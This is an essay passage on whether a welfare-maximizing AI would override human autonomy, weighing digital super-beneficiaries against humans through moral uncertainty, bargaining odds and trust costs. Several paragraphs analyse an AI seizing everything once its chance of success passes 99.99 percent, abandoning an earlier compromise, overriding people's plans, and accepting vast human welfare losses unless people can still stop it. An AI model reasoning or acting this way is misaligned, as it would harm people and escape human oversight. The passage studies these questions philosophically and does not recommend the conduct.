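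It better describes how much control people would have. A person can be very rich and still depend entirely on a neighbor's goodwill. Shulman and Bostrom note that under democratic principles an enormous majority of digital minds would be entitled to political control, including control of the property system. They think the compromise would be harder to maintain than to describe, and suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve it.

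A pure welfare maximizer forced to choose between A and B would choose B, as claimed. But someone who only leans toward utilitarianism wouldn't necessarily do the same. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse human extinction. Many of them are presumably unsure that utilitarianism is true.

Even a small doubt about total utilitarianism can make C a better choice than B. Suppose an AI scores each policy from 0 to 1 on each moral view, using the paper's figures. It gives a probability p to the ordinary human perspective and the rest to total utilitarianism. Choosing C instead of B gains 0.9 on the first view and loses 0.0001 on the second, so C is better if 0.9p is more than 0.0001 × (1 − p), which is true when p is above about 1 in 9,000.

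The result depends on giving both views the same scale. If the AI compares the views in units of welfare, the enormous number of happy digital minds may outweigh everything else, even if utilitarianism is unlikely to be true. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some ways of handling uncertainty lead to this conclusion, but they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

The other reply is that compromising is better than fighting. Suppose trying to take everything has a 99 percent chance of success and otherwise leaves the super-beneficiaries with nothing. The attempt is then worth 0.99 to a utilitarian, compared with 0.9999 for policy C. So the maximizer should share unless its chance of winning is above 99.99 percent. A sufficiently powerful AI might pass that threshold, even after agreeing to share when it was weaker.

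The commentary's own solution is Eigenism, the theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. An impartial maximizer can't adopt Eigenism, and the theory may not even reliably favor humans, since Shulman and Bostrom had already pointed out that people might have closer ties to an AI assistant or coworker than to strangers on the other side of the world.

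### What still protects people when others gain

Maya's interest in running her own life (A) is limited by how much welfare one life can contain, even if autonomy is a major part of that welfare, but E can grow with every additional stranger, chicken or digital mind affected. Reasons based on her happiness, her self-knowledge or the constitutive value of her choices therefore protect her autonomy when overriding it would bring others small gains, but not when the gains would be large.

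The loss of trust, S, can grow along with E because it also falls on many people. Suppose the AI canceled 100,000 people's plans each year for the sake of strangers, gaining 3 units each time. If 10 million others each lost 0.05 units because they could no longer plan their lives, the loss would be 500,000 units and the gain only 300,000. Many people also benefit from what they learn from one another's experiments, so that benefit can also be comparable in size to a large E. Both reasons are stronger against secretive or unpredictable interference than against a published tax.

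The AI's ignorance still matters, but Maya is no longer the person to ask. Mill thought the public was more often right about duties to others than about private conduct, because people judge their own interests when they judge what others owe them. The AI could ask the people whom the charity helps. It can't ask the chickens, or digital minds that don't exist yet, so its estimate of E may depend heavily on a theory of welfare that they can't correct.

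In the extreme case, none of the ordinary losses would be large enough to deter a welfare maximizer. If all 8 billion people lost 50 units of welfare each, the total loss would be 400 billion units, and a maximizer would accept it if it expected super-beneficiaries to gain a thousand times as much. It would hold back only if it doubted its theory or its estimates, or if people could still stop it.
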